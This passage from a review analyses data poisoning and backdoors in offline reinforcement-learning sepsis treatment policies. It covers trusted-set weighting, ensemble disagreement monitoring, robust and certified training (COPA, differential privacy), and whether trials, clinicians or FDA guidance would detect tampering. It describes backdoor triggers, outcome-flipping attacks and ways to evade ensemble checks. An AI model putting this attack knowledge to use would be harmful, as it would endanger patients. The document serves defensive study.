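In *dataRLsec*, Pandian and Kshetri (2026) propose using a small set of trusted trajectories to judge the rest. The method first checks the trusted set against a stored hash. It then trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell trusted trajectories from those in the main dataset, and gives more weight to trajectories that resemble the trusted ones. It uses these weights to train a policy that imitates the recorded actions.

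If the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of trajectories from both sets and estimates a probability d that a trajectory is trusted, the trajectory's weight is usually d/(1 − d). A trajectory with d = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with d = 0.1 gets 0.11, so the first counts about 36 times as much in the policy's training.

The hash verifies only the trusted set, not the main dataset. If no stored hash exists, the method computes one from the current trusted set, so a set altered before the first run would pass every later check. The published steps also stop training when verification succeeds and continue when it fails, apparently by mistake, so following them literally would mean rejecting intact data and accepting altered data.

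The evidence for the defence is thin. Pandian and Kshetri show a simulated running robot before and after someone poisons its data, but give no results for a robot trained with the defence. They acknowledge that a clean reference set may not exist in every field, that the set has to be representative, and that carefully designed attacks could still succeed.

For sepsis, a hospital might build the trusted set from stays that staff had checked against the original charts. A few hundred stays would include few examples of rare conditions, so the discriminator could give low weights to genuine but unusual patients. Because the policy only imitates clinicians, falsely recorded survivals could not affect it directly, but it also could not learn which treatments worked better.

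### Watching for disagreement between models

Abtahi and colleagues propose MEDLEY, a system that runs several different models on the same cases and shows where they disagree instead of averaging their outputs. If poisoning has affected only one model, its advice should begin to differ from the others'. Staff would then investigate whether the cause was a hard case, a better model or altered data.

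The system looks for patterns of disagreement between models because individual disagreements are common. Abtahi and colleagues note that radiologists on expert panels disagree on about 3–5% of cases. If models normally disagreed on 4% of 10,000 decisions, there would be 400 disagreements, give or take about 40 by chance. An attack that added 50 more might show up in the total, but nobody could tell which 50 it had caused. Disagreements concentrated in one group of patients, or a cluster that appeared suddenly, would be easier to trace.

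They label all their configurations "unvalidated" and have not assessed how much computing the configurations need or whether hospitals could run them. None of the configurations is for a treatment policy. The closest is a set of programs for scheduling operating rooms. Human schedulers would review any disagreements between the programs.

To catch tampering by comparing sepsis policies, the models would have to be trained on different data. Five algorithms trained on the same altered copy of MIMIC-IV could all learn the same mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it. In the BAFFLE experiments on simulated robots and driving, all nine algorithms learned the backdoor. Training on separate hospitals' data would help, but those policies would also disagree for reasons other than tampering. NCSC-NZ recommends a similar comparison between models trained on different datasets or subsets,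 but warns that it is complex and may not be practical where the risk is low.

### Do privacy rules get in the way?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes tampering harder to find. A coordinated attack may be visible only to someone who compares many patients' records, but both HIPAA (the US health privacy law) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation put conditions on such comparisons. Hospitals may need ethics approval, data-use agreements or a documented legal basis. Most avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because of the compliance risk. A hospital may also need evidence of an attack to justify the search that would produce that evidence.

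Abtahi and colleagues partly concede that this argument has limits. Both laws allow hospitals to process data for their own operations or for legitimate security purposes, and they describe the difficulties as operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. Their estimate that attacks commonly go undetected for 6 to 12 months is based on expert judgement, not on measurements of real cases.

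The argument also applies more to hospitals than to users of shared research data. Anyone with access to MIMIC-IV can already compare all its patients, but lacks information that de-identification removed, such as real dates. Because de-identification changes identifiers and dates, a hash of the hospital's original table can never match a hash of the released one, and outsiders have to trust that step. The hospital could run its checks before de-identification, while it still has the names, dates and edit logs.

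The European Union can address data tampering in law through the rules for the European Health Data Space, which will connect health data systems in 27 countries, covering about 450 million people. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the measures that put it into operation. Abtahi and colleagues want those measures to require security certification for vendors and tests against deliberate attacks. They also suggest that national authorities look for anomalies together without pooling their patients' records.

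## Can a policy be trained to withstand altered records?

Some learning algorithms limit the damage that altered records can do to a policy, and a few come with a certificate, a proved bound on that damage. These algorithms could help when data checks miss altered records, because they don't require anyone to find those records first. The evidence is mathematical proofs and tests on simulated robots, games and driving, so applying it to patient records is an inference. The proofs also show that there is a limit to how much any algorithm can reduce the damage.

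### A loss that more data cannot remove

Suppose the records show that 80 of 100 patients survived on dose A, and 18 of 20 similar patients survived on dose B. If the records are accurate, B is better, with a survival rate of 90% compared with 80% for A. But if an attacker changed four deaths under B to survivals, B's true survival rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and A is better. The records are the same in both cases, so whichever dose an algorithm recommends, survival will be 10 percentage points lower than with the other dose in one of them.

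Data from ten times as many patients would reduce errors due to chance, but not the error from tampering if the attacker could still alter the same share of the records. Dose B would then have 200 patients, and the attacker could change 40 outcomes instead of four, again moving B's survival rate by 20 points.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a general limit. Whatever algorithm researchers use, there is some decision problem and some attack for which it has at most a one-in-four chance of keeping its loss below roughly

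d × H × α.

The loss is how far the learned policy's average return falls below the best policy's, when the average reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. H is the number of steps, α is the fraction of transitions altered, and d is the number of features that describe a state and treatment. If the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every combination of state and treatment, d is the number of combinations.

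The factor d appears because an attacker can concentrate all the alterations on one combination. The rarest of d combinations makes up at most 1/d of the data, so an attacker who can alter a fraction α of all records can alter a fraction dα of the records for that combination. The limit holds even if the attacker can change only rewards and knows how common each combination is but can't see individual records.

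The factor of H still applies to sepsis policies, even though they usually receive a reward only at the last step. Last steps make up only one in H of the transitions, and an attacker can use the whole budget on them.

The benchmark that Choudhary and colleagues built from MIMIC-III has 17,900 combinations of state and treatment, so the limit rules out any general protection once α reaches about 1/17,900, or 0.0056%. In a cohort of 20,000 stays with 360,000 transitions, that is about 20 transitions. A simpler policy might use 20 measurements and learn a separate weight for each one under each of the 25 treatments. Then d is 500, and the threshold rises to 0.2%, or 720 transitions. Describing patients more simply can make a policy harder to attack, but it can also hide differences that should change their treatment.

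The limit applies to the worst case, and a particular medical problem may be easier. If dose B had truly saved only 30% of its patients, four false survivals would have raised its recorded survival rate to 50% without changing which dose the policy chose. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues hope their test for problems that naturally resist reward poisoning will help researchers design such problems. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) extends the theoretical work to sparse problems, in which only a few of many features matter.

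### Robust value iteration

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes fairly close to the limit. It works backwards from the last step:

1. Divide the transitions at random into H groups, one for each step.
2. For the last step, fit a regression that predicts the reward from the features of the state and treatment. The regression must be robust, meaning that a small share of false records can move it only slightly.
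3. If the data cover some treatments poorly, subtract a penalty from their estimates. Keep every estimate within the range of possible returns.
4. Take the best treatment's estimate as the value of each state, add it to the reward of the step before, and fit the regression again. Repeat until the first step.

When the data cover every combination well, the algorithm needs no penalty and its loss has two parts. One shrinks as the number of records grows, while the other stays at roughly H³α/ξ however many records there are. The term ξ measures coverage, and in a table of states and treatments it is the rarest combination's share of the data. Even with the best possible coverage, this guarantee is weaker than the lower limit by a factor of about H², or 324 for an 18-step trajectory.

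Hospital records do not cover every combination, so the algorithm needs the penalty, which for a table is roughly

H√(α/ν),

where ν is the combination's share of the data. If researchers assume that 1% of records are false, a combination with 4% of the data loses half the highest possible return, and one with 1% or less loses all of it. Among 17,900 combinations, the average share is 0.0056%. Almost every treatment would score zero, and the algorithm would have nothing to choose between.

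The penalty also requires researchers to know α, or a close upper limit on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this requirement is unavoidable when coverage is incomplete. Suppose 200 of 20,000 patients received a treatment and all survived, while only half of the others did. The treatment may work extraordinarily well, or it may have killed everyone who received it and an attacker altered all 200 records, 1% of the total. An algorithm that finds the best policy from enough clean data has to choose this treatment, which is disastrous if the records were altered. An algorithm that always allows for 1% tampering has to reject the treatment, even if it works.

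An offline algorithm can't give a treatment to more patients to check whether it works as well as the records suggest, as an algorithm that gathers new data could. Hospitals also don't know what fraction of their records someone has altered. Since the fraction is most likely zero, making any allowance for tampering would usually mean giving up good treatments for no benefit.

### Robust IQL and TRACER

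In 2021, Zhang and colleagues had no practical version of their method for neural networks. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) took a more experimental approach in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*. They first added random noise to 30% of the transitions in simulated robot data and compared existing algorithms. Behavioural cloning lost 0.4% of its score, but that score was already low without the noise. Among the algorithms that learn from rewards, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) was the most robust.

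They traced this to the way IQL builds its policy. Like behavioural cloning, it copies recorded actions, but it gives each one the weight

exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]),

where V(s) is the estimated value of the state and β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. A false reward can change a weight, but the policy still imitates actions that appear in the data.

IQL remained vulnerable to false next states, because they can produce extreme targets for the estimates of Q. Robust IQL makes three changes to deal with this and other kinds of corruption:

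- It puts all measurements on a common scale, so that those with large values do not dominate.
- It replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows quickly for small errors but only in a straight line for large ones. With a threshold of 1, an error of 10 costs 9.5 instead of 50.
- It trains several estimates of Q and uses one of the lower ones. Altered records tend to make the estimates disagree, so the policy gives those records less weight.

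*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRACER, which builds on Robust IQL. TRACER estimates a distribution of possible values for each action, rather than a single value, using the recorded states, actions and rewards as evidence. It measures the spread of that distribution by its entropy and gives less weight to records for which the entropy is high.

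The table compares these learners on three simulated robots, with a corruption rate of 30%. A score of 100 is expert performance. In the adversarial tests, the attacker either used value functions trained beforehand to search for harmful changes or reversed the rewards. The averages for all four elements come from the scores for the individual robots.

| Algorithm | One element altered: random | One element altered: adversarial | All four altered: random | All four altered: adversarial |
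|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-Learning | 35.5 | 26.6 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| IQL | 43.6 | 33.1 | 20.8 | 15.7 |
| Robust IQL | 60.0 | 56.2 | 23.3 | 17.3 |
| TRACER | 61.1 | 58.1 | 28.5 | 20.6 |

When only one element of the data was altered (states, actions, rewards or next states), Robust IQL improved on IQL by 38% under random corruption and by 70% under adversarial corruption. TRACER added only one or two points. When all four elements were altered together, TRACER beat Robust IQL by 22% under random corruption and 19% under adversarial corruption, but every algorithm scored below 30.

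The tests with all four elements are probably the better guide to hospital data. A false lactate value appears in the next state of one transition and the state of the following one, and it also affects a reward like the one in OVISS. A false record of a dose changes the action and may make the next blood pressure look implausible for that dose.

The adversarial tests are also easier to withstand than a determined attack. An attacker who knew that the victim used Robust IQL could look for changes that keep its several estimates in agreement. The scores measure ordinary performance, which a backdoor barely affects, so they provide little evidence about whether these learners would resist one.

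#### Would the same methods work with deaths and survivals?

The Huber loss could cause problems with sepsis data even without an attacker. It reduces the influence of extreme values, but when most patients survive, deaths are the extreme values. Suppose 17 of 20 patients given a treatment survive, with rewards of +15 for survival and −15 for death. The average reward is 10.5, but the value that minimizes the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 is 14.8.

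If only 14 of the 20 survive, the average drops to 6, but the Huber estimate drops only to 14.6. Two treatments with survival rates of 85% and 70% would therefore look almost the same. A larger threshold would bring the estimates closer to the true averages, but it would also give false outcomes more influence. The robots don't have this problem because they receive many small rewards instead of one large reward or penalty at the end.

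Giving less weight to uncertain records could discount the sickest patients, just as deleting anomalies could. To test the entropy measure, the TRACER team drew batches of 32 clean and 32 altered records and compared the average entropy of the two groups. As training went on, the altered group had the higher average more often. This does not show that the measure can identify individual false records, and hospital data contain far more legitimate oddities than simulator data.

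### What has the work of 2025 and 2026 added?

Later researchers have mostly tried to improve on Robust IQL or to use information that it lacks. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) notes that Robust IQL still loses much of its performance when states, or several elements at once, are altered. The paper attributes this to false data leading training to "sharp" solutions, where a small change in the network's parameters greatly increases the error. Its method searches for parameters whose neighbours also have low error, and it improved both IQL and Robust IQL on simulated tasks under random and adversarial corruption. Because the method changes only the training procedure, researchers could add it to a sepsis learner without redesigning the learner.

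*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) trains a policy on data in which 30% of the records contain random noise, then continues training it through new trials, with a corruption rate of 50%. This is reasonable for a robot, but in intensive care the new trials would be experiments on patients, guided by a policy that may have learned from false records.

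A hospital could more easily adopt *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025), which dataRLsec uses to weight trajectories by their resemblance to a trusted set. The method requires no knowledge of how an attacker altered the data. Pandian and Kshetri suggest combining it with adversarial training, which uses deliberately harmful examples. They also note that the method assumes the dataset and the type of contamination do not change over time. A shared database with new releases would not always meet those conditions.

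*Drift Q-Learning* (June 2026) tested a new learner on data in which 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions had been replaced with random ones. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, it beat the other methods at every level. In a maze, ReBRAC did better at lower levels of corruption, but Drift Q-Learning was best at 40%. In a hospital, the 40% level would be comparable to a randomly wrong dose in two of every five records. That is far more than ordinary charting errors would cause, and it is unlike what a careful attacker would do.

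These newer methods have improved scores, but none of the scores tells a hospital how badly its own policy could go wrong.

### How 50 policies can vote

A certificate addresses that question directly. Wu and colleagues introduced the first practical ones for offline reinforcement learning in COPA, which works as follows:

1. A hash function assigns each trajectory to one of, say, 50 parts. The assignment depends only on that trajectory, so altering one patient's record cannot move another patient to a different part.
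2. The learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each part.
3. For each new patient, all 50 policies vote on the treatment, and the one with the most votes wins.
4. The gap between the winner and the runner-up determines how much tampering the decision can tolerate.

Adding or deleting one trajectory affects one part, and so at most one vote. A changed vote takes one from the winner and may give one to the runner-up, so it narrows the gap by at most two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of additions or deletions that cannot change the treatment is

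K = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the 67-year-old woman in septic shock is a new patient, and the policies vote 34 to 16 for a low dose of norepinephrine. Nine changed votes could produce a tie at 25 each, so the decision is certain to stay the same after eight patients are added or deleted. A replaced patient counts as two changes because the false version may land in a different part, so the certificate covers four replacements. The guarantee is the same whether the attacker changed one blood pressure or invented the entire stay.

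This guarantee also covers backdoors. If the vote on a patient who shows the trigger has a large enough gap, no backdoor planted within the certified number of changes can alter her treatment. The guarantee also applies when researchers already have altered data. If the changes fall within the certified number, the original data would have led to the same treatment.

#### The guarantee on total reward

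COPA's second guarantee is a minimum total reward. At each step, the method lists every action that the permitted amount of tampering could cause the policy to choose. It follows each of those actions to the next state, repeats the process, and finds the lowest total reward among the paths.

To follow the paths, Wu and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and they need a simulator to find that state. Patients do not respond so predictably, and no simulator can reliably predict how this woman would have responded to a different dose. Even with a perfect simulator, three possible treatments at each of 18 steps would produce 387 million paths. For sepsis, only the guarantee about individual treatments seems usable.

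#### Votes from earlier time steps

Sometimes the vote is close even though the policies agreed a moment earlier, so COPA can count votes from several recent steps together. In an example by Wu and colleagues, six policies are tied 3–3 at the current step, and a single changed vote could alter the action. Over the last seven steps, the count is 36 to 6, and the decision tolerates two changes. Another version sets the number of recent steps automatically.

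The next table shows the results with 50 policies trained by deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm. Freeway is a game about crossing a busy road, Breakout is a game with a ball and paddle, and Highway is a driving simulator. "Tolerated" is the average number of additions or deletions that could not change an action.

| Task | Score of one ordinary policy | Vote on current step: score | Tolerated | Vote on last four steps: score | Tolerated |
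|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 2.1 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 13.4 | 6.3 |

Counting earlier votes helped slightly in Freeway, where the right action is usually to keep moving forward. Scores collapsed in the other two tasks, where the right action changes quickly. Septic shock can also change quickly. With four-hour windows, a vote over four steps would let readings from 12 hours earlier influence the current dose, even though the patient's blood pressure may have recovered since then.

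### Certificates from differential privacy

Liu and colleagues instead obtain certificates using differential privacy, which researchers developed to stop a published model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. It limits how much any one record can influence the result, so it also limits the effect of an altered record.

At each training step, the algorithm draws a random sample of the data and calculates how each record, or each whole trajectory, would change the policy. It caps each change at a fixed size, adds random noise to the combined change, and updates the policy. Liu and colleagues repeat the training to produce 50 policies, which differ because of the noise.

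In its simplest form, the resulting guarantee on average reward is

J′ ≥ e^(−η)(J − bq).

J is the average reward of policies trained on clean data, and J′ is the average reward after poisoning. Rewards range from zero to b. The privacy loss η limits how far the altered records can shift the probability of any outcome, and q is a small allowance for cases this limit does not cover.

Suppose a policy saves 85% of patients. Ignoring q, if the permitted tampering gives η = 0.1, at least 77% (0.85 × 0.905) would still survive. With five times as many altered records, η would be about 0.5 and the guarantee would fall to 52%. Adding more noise during training keeps η smaller but also makes the policy less accurate. Liu and colleagues use a tighter way of adding up the privacy loss for their main results.

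Unlike COPA's minimum reward, this guarantee allows for chance in how the environment responds, and also works for doses on a continuous scale. The next table shows how much it reduced performance in two games, again with deep Q-learning. "Tolerated" is now the average number of trajectories that can be changed without altering an action.

| Training method | Freeway: score | Tolerated | Breakout: score | Tolerated |
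|---|---|---|---|---|
| no protection | 20.1 | – | 385.4 | – |
| low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| high noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |

At medium noise, the privacy method and COPA had similar scores. The privacy method tolerated almost six times as many changes as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout. High noise lowered the score by 20% in Freeway and 30% in Breakout. With another learning algorithm, C51, the Breakout score fell by 74%, from 389.3 to 102.7.

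The certified minimum can be much lower than the reward after an actual attack. Liu and colleagues reversed the rewards in 10% of the trajectories for a simulated running robot trained with medium noise. The average score was 68.5, and the certified minimum was 48.8. With 20% of trajectories altered, the average was 61.0 and the certified minimum was 23.2. A hospital would know only that the true worst case lies between the certified minimum and the score under the most harmful attack anyone has tried.

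### What lies behind 7% and 0.008%?

Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees at least half the original reward in Freeway with 7.17% of the training trajectories poisoned, compared with only 0.008% for COPA. The percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes, so the roughly 900-fold difference between them is not a direct measure of improvement.

The Freeway dataset used for the privacy method has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is about 70. COPA's figure of 0.008% makes sense only for Wu and colleagues' dataset of 121,892 trajectories, where it is about 10. The same calculation for Breakout gives about 75 trajectories for the privacy method and 16 for COPA. The privacy method's number is therefore about seven times COPA's in Freeway and five times in Breakout. These ratios double if the attacker replaces trajectories, because COPA counts each replacement twice.

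The guarantees also cover different things. COPA's applies to individual Freeway runs, cut to 400 steps to keep the search manageable, while the privacy method's applies to the average reward over full games of about 2,000 steps. COPA's guarantee is certain if its assumptions hold, whereas the other relies on estimates from repeated runs and has a chance of being wrong, which Liu and colleagues set at 0.1%. Their guarantee is still more useful for an environment with randomness. But this does not mean that a hospital with records of 20,000 stays could tolerate 1,400 (7%) of them being false.

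### What would a certificate cost in medicine?

COPA can tolerate at most half as many changes as there are policies. With 50 policies and a unanimous vote, the maximum is 25 additions or deletions, or 12 replaced patients, which is 0.06% of a cohort of 20,000 stays. Tolerating 200 replaced patients, or 1%, would take at least 800 policies that all agreed, each trained on about 25 stays. A policy trained on 25 patients with sepsis would be close to useless, even if no one had altered the data.

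Splitting the data would harm recommendations for rare treatments first. If 20 patients in a particular state received dose B and the hash spread them over 50 parts, about 33 parts would contain none of them. The policies trained on those parts would have no evidence for dose B, so it would probably lose the vote even if it were the best dose. It would therefore be very hard to get dose B recommended, whether the records supporting it were altered or accurate.

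Differential privacy has a similar drawback. The cap and the noise limit the influence of 20 genuine patients as much as that of 20 invented ones. The certificate depends on this equal treatment because the method doesn't identify which records are false. A large cohort would make the noise less harmful overall, but it wouldn't add evidence about a treatment that only 20 patients received.

The usual preparation of sepsis data could also invalidate a certificate. Researchers often use the whole cohort to group patients into states, rescale measurements and fill in missing values. One altered stay could then slightly change the data in all 50 parts, which would break COPA's rule that one change affects one vote. Researchers would have to carry out these steps separately within each part or base them on trusted data. To count altered patients rather than altered stays, they would also need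 to keep all of a patient's stays in one part. For the privacy method, they would have to include the preparation steps when calculating the privacy loss.

A further problem with the guarantee on average reward is that it requires an estimate of J. Liu and colleagues estimated J by running their policies 500 times in an undamaged game. A hospital would have to use off-policy evaluation, whose result can depend on a few dozen records that an attacker may also have altered. If the estimate of J is too high, the certified minimum will be too high.

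Even a valid certificate is not evidence that the original policy was good. A policy that gives every patient the same dose, whatever the data contain, has a perfect certificate against any amount of poisoning. More realistically, all 50 policies might learn to withdraw treatment because the data did not record which patients were receiving palliative care. COPA would then give this harmful advice its highest possible certificate because the vote would be unanimous.

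A protected policy would certainly be less accurate, while the attack it guards against may never happen. A 20% lower score in the game Freeway means fewer successful road crossings, but it can't be converted into a number of deaths from sepsis. Before accepting lower accuracy, a hospital would have to compare the protected and unprotected policies on its own patients' records, and the difference might be too small for off-policy evaluation to measure reliably.

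More modestly, COPA could be used to show clinicians the vote without using it to choose the treatment. This would require neither a simulator nor an estimate of the policy's value. A vote of 34 to 16 would mean that replacing four patients in the dataset could not have changed the recommendation. A vote of 26 to 24 would mean that adding or deleting one stay could have produced a tie. The clinician would then have good reason to give the recommendation little weight, even if every record was genuine.

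## Would the effects of tampering be noticed before patients were harmed?

If data checks and protective training both missed the altered records, reviewers, other hospitals, regulators and clinicians could still reject the resulting policy. They would probably stop a policy that gave absurd advice, but one that gave sound advice to most patients and harmful advice to a small group would be much harder to stop. Nobody appears to have tested whether these safeguards would stop a deliberately poisoned treatment policy. Most attack experiments used simulators, robots or games, so what follows about hospitals is largely inference.

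### Peer review and a second hospital

Peer reviewers usually see the results and a description of the data, but not the records themselves. They would question a result only if it seemed impossible. Many papers that used the Kaggle stroke and diabetes tables passed peer review.

Careful studies include tests that can reveal a faulty analysis. Kalimouttou and colleagues checked whether their vasopressin rule seemed to affect whether deaths fell in odd- or even-numbered time blocks, which it could not actually do. But if someone had changed deaths to survivals among patients who received vasopressin early, the remaining deaths would probably still have been spread evenly between odd and even blocks. The team also calculated how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to explain away the result, but this calculation relies on the recorded outcomes being true.

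Data from a second hospital provide a better check on altered evaluation data. Most of the external patients in the OVISS study came from Pittsburgh, whose records are not public and which the researchers obtained under a data-sharing agreement. If an attacker had altered only MIMIC-IV and eICU, the results on those datasets might have differed from the results on Pittsburgh's. Kalimouttou and colleagues found a consistent association across the external datasets, which is some evidence against a large distortion in just one of them.

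The researchers also repeated the evaluation by sex, by race and for patients under and over 65. Suppose a policy gave harmful advice only to patients with liver failure, who made up 5% of the total. These patients would be spread across all of those groups, so none of the comparisons would single them out. The eICU sample of 910 patients would contain only about 46 of them.

### Silent running

In a silent run, the software receives live patient data and records its advice without showing it to staff. The hospital can check that readings arrive correctly and look for dangerous doses in the advice. It can also use the new records it collects for another off-policy evaluation. Someone who had tampered only with an old research database could not have altered these records.

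A silent run does not show what would happen to patients if staff followed the policy's advice. Disagreement with clinicians is a poor sign of tampering, because a new policy is supposed to differ from current practice, as the OVISS rule did. Someone still has to judge whether the difference is an improvement.

A backdoor could easily stay hidden. If the trigger occurs naturally in one patient in 1,000, a silent run on 500 patients has only a 39% chance of including a patient who has it. An attacker who has to enter the trigger deliberately can wait until the run is over.

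### What a trial could miss

A randomised trial compares the outcomes of patients treated with and without the policy's advice. False survival records in an old database don't change those outcomes, so the trial would reveal a policy that harmed most patients, but only after some participants had been harmed. A committee that reviews the results during the trial can stop the trial early to limit how many are harmed.

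Harm to a small group is harder to see. Suppose a trial enrolls 4,000 patients with septic shock and treats half of them according to the policy. Suppose also that 40% would normally die, which is within the 28% to 44% range of hospital death rates in the OVISS datasets. If the policy raises the death rate to 60% in 5% of the patients treated under it and has no effect on the rest, 60 of the 100 affected patients die instead of 40. The death rate for all patients treated under the policy rises only from 40% to 41%. Chance alone would typically produce a larger difference between the two halves of the trial, about 1.5 percentage points.

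Comparing outcomes for the affected patients alone would probably reveal the harm, but the researchers would need a reason to look at that group. If the policy also lowered the death rate by 3 percentage points for everyone else, the overall rate would fall by nearly 2 points, and the policy would look beneficial in the trial.

A hospital that monitored deaths after adopting the policy would have fewer patients to work with. With 500 cases of septic shock a year, the same harm would mean 205 deaths instead of 200, when the yearly figure normally varies by about 11 in either direction. The affected group of 25 patients would have 15 deaths instead of 10, but a hospital that watched 20 groups of this size would have about an even chance of seeing at least one with 15 or more deaths when nothing was wrong.

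### Would a clinician refuse bad advice?

An experienced intensive-care doctor would probably ignore a policy's advice to give no vasopressor to the 67-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 58. The doctor would have less reason to object if the policy advised two litres of fluid instead of one, because doctors already disagree about such doses. Clinicians are therefore less likely to notice tampering that promotes one common treatment over another than tampering that promotes a bizarre treatment.

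Experiments show that AI advice influences doctors' prescriptions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patient cases each. In some cases the doctors also saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with an explanation. The AI suggestions changed the doses significantly, and the explanations did not add to the effect. The experiment did not test whether doctors could recognise harmful advice.

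Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of bad AI advice on diagnosis rather than treatment. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 hospital clinicians judged written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Explanations of what the models had relied on did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

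That bias closely resembles a backdoor whose trigger is the patient's age. The participants worked through cases on a screen, without a patient to examine or a colleague to ask, so clinicians on a ward might catch more errors. But a wrong diagnosis often becomes obvious later, whereas a doctor who follows bad dosing advice never learns how the patient would have done on another dose.

Clinicians can also reject good advice. The OVISS rule recommended vasopressin far more often than clinicians used it. A doctor who rejected every unfamiliar recommendation would be protected from some tampering, but would gain little from a policy that improved on current practice.

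### How likely is an attack?

Abtahi and colleagues describe eight attack scenarios, none of them a documented incident. They rate their confidence as medium in five and low in three. A lack of documented cases would not prove that attacks are rare, because a hospital that never checks its training data for tampering will not find any.

The estimate that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough comes from other kinds of model. The table gives three examples. The success rate is how often an input containing a trigger produces the behaviour the attacker wants.

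| Model | Poisoned samples | Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 250–500 | 1–100 million tokens (short pieces of text) | 60–80% |
| Image classifiers | 100–500 | 10,000–1 million images | 70–95% |
| Reinforcement learning for scheduling, in simulation | 150–300 | 10,000–50,000 episodes | 65–80% |

Abtahi and colleagues attribute the small number of poisoned samples needed to repetition. If training goes through the data three to five times, 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures, however much clean data there is. The same reasoning could apply to a backdoor in a neural network that chooses treatments, because few clean records would contain a rare trigger and counteract the poisoned ones.

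It does not apply to a policy that compares average survival. In the earlier example, five false survivals were enough to make dose B look better than dose A. With ten times as many patients on each dose and the same survival rates, an attacker would need 41. The attack's success depends on the share of altered records among patients who received the treatment, so a larger dataset offers some protection.

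Estimates of how long tampering would go unnoticed are even less certain. Abtahi and colleagues expect that a poisoned operating-room schedule would be discovered in 3 to 6 months, a poisoned radiology model in 6 to 12 months, and a poisoned organ-allocation system in 3 to 5 years. These figures are judgements about hypothetical scenarios, not measurements, and none concerns a sepsis policy. They expect organ allocation to take longest partly because it involves few patients and outcomes take years to appear. Deaths from sepsis usually come much sooner, but harm confined to a small group would still take time to accumulate.

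#### The case that attackers will choose something simpler

Criminals would make money far sooner from ransomware or insurance fraud than from poisoning a research database. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays, so attackers can demand money immediately. In February 2024, a ransomware attack shut down much of Change Healthcare, a US company that processes insurance claims, and the company's owner paid a ransom of about $22 million.

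This is a convincing account of what most criminals will do, but it doesn't cover attackers who want something other than a quick payment. Abtahi and colleagues suggest, for example, that an insurer might want biased triage to reduce claims. Known incidents are also a misleading guide to how common each attack is, because ransomware attackers have to reveal the attack to demand a ransom, while data poisoning works only if nobody notices it.

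An intruder who can encrypt a hospital's records for ransom may be able to edit them too, so tampering could take little extra effort once the intruder is inside. The intruder would still have to know which records to change and hope that a treatment policy was eventually trained on them. Ransomware and fraud are probably much more common threats to hospitals for now, but research data is still worth guarding because one undetected change could spread widely.

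### What US regulators ask for

The Food and Drug Administration, which reviews software that counts as a medical device, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 that lists data poisoning as a risk. The FDA suggests that makers authenticate their data, use cryptographic hashes and anomaly detection, and consider training on deliberately harmful examples. It also says makers should explain how their security tests address the risks to the model. Those tests should include at least fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed inputs, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Neither test would expose a policy that recommends the wrong dose when every input looks normal.

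The draft's requests about data are more relevant to shared patient datasets. A maker should name the hospitals that supplied the data, give the collection dates and explain why any existing database is appropriate. The FDA also asks whether the test data are independent of the training data, for example because they come from different hospitals, and whether the developers had no access to the test data. A company that trained and tested a policy on the same altered release would therefore have difficulty showing that its test data were independent.

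Testing could still miss harm to a small group. Under the draft, makers should analyse results by sex, age, race, disease and hospital, among other factors, but they need enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a subgroup only if they make a specific claim about it. The test data's "reference standard" is also taken to be the best available truth about each patient's condition. This works better for a program that detects pneumonia than for a treatment policy, because the data contain no right answer to check the policy's advice against.

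The guidance is not binding and remains a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The draft may already be having some effect. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a dramatic increase in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning, even for products that do not connect to the internet.

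The draft builds on the FDA's 2023 guidance on device cybersecurity, whose objectives include the integrity of data and software. The draft's recommendations are also meant to help makers of "cyber devices" meet their security duties under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. These duties concern the maker's product, so they do not require the maintainers of MIMIC-IV to sign a release or keep a public log of changes.

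#### Decision support that is not a device

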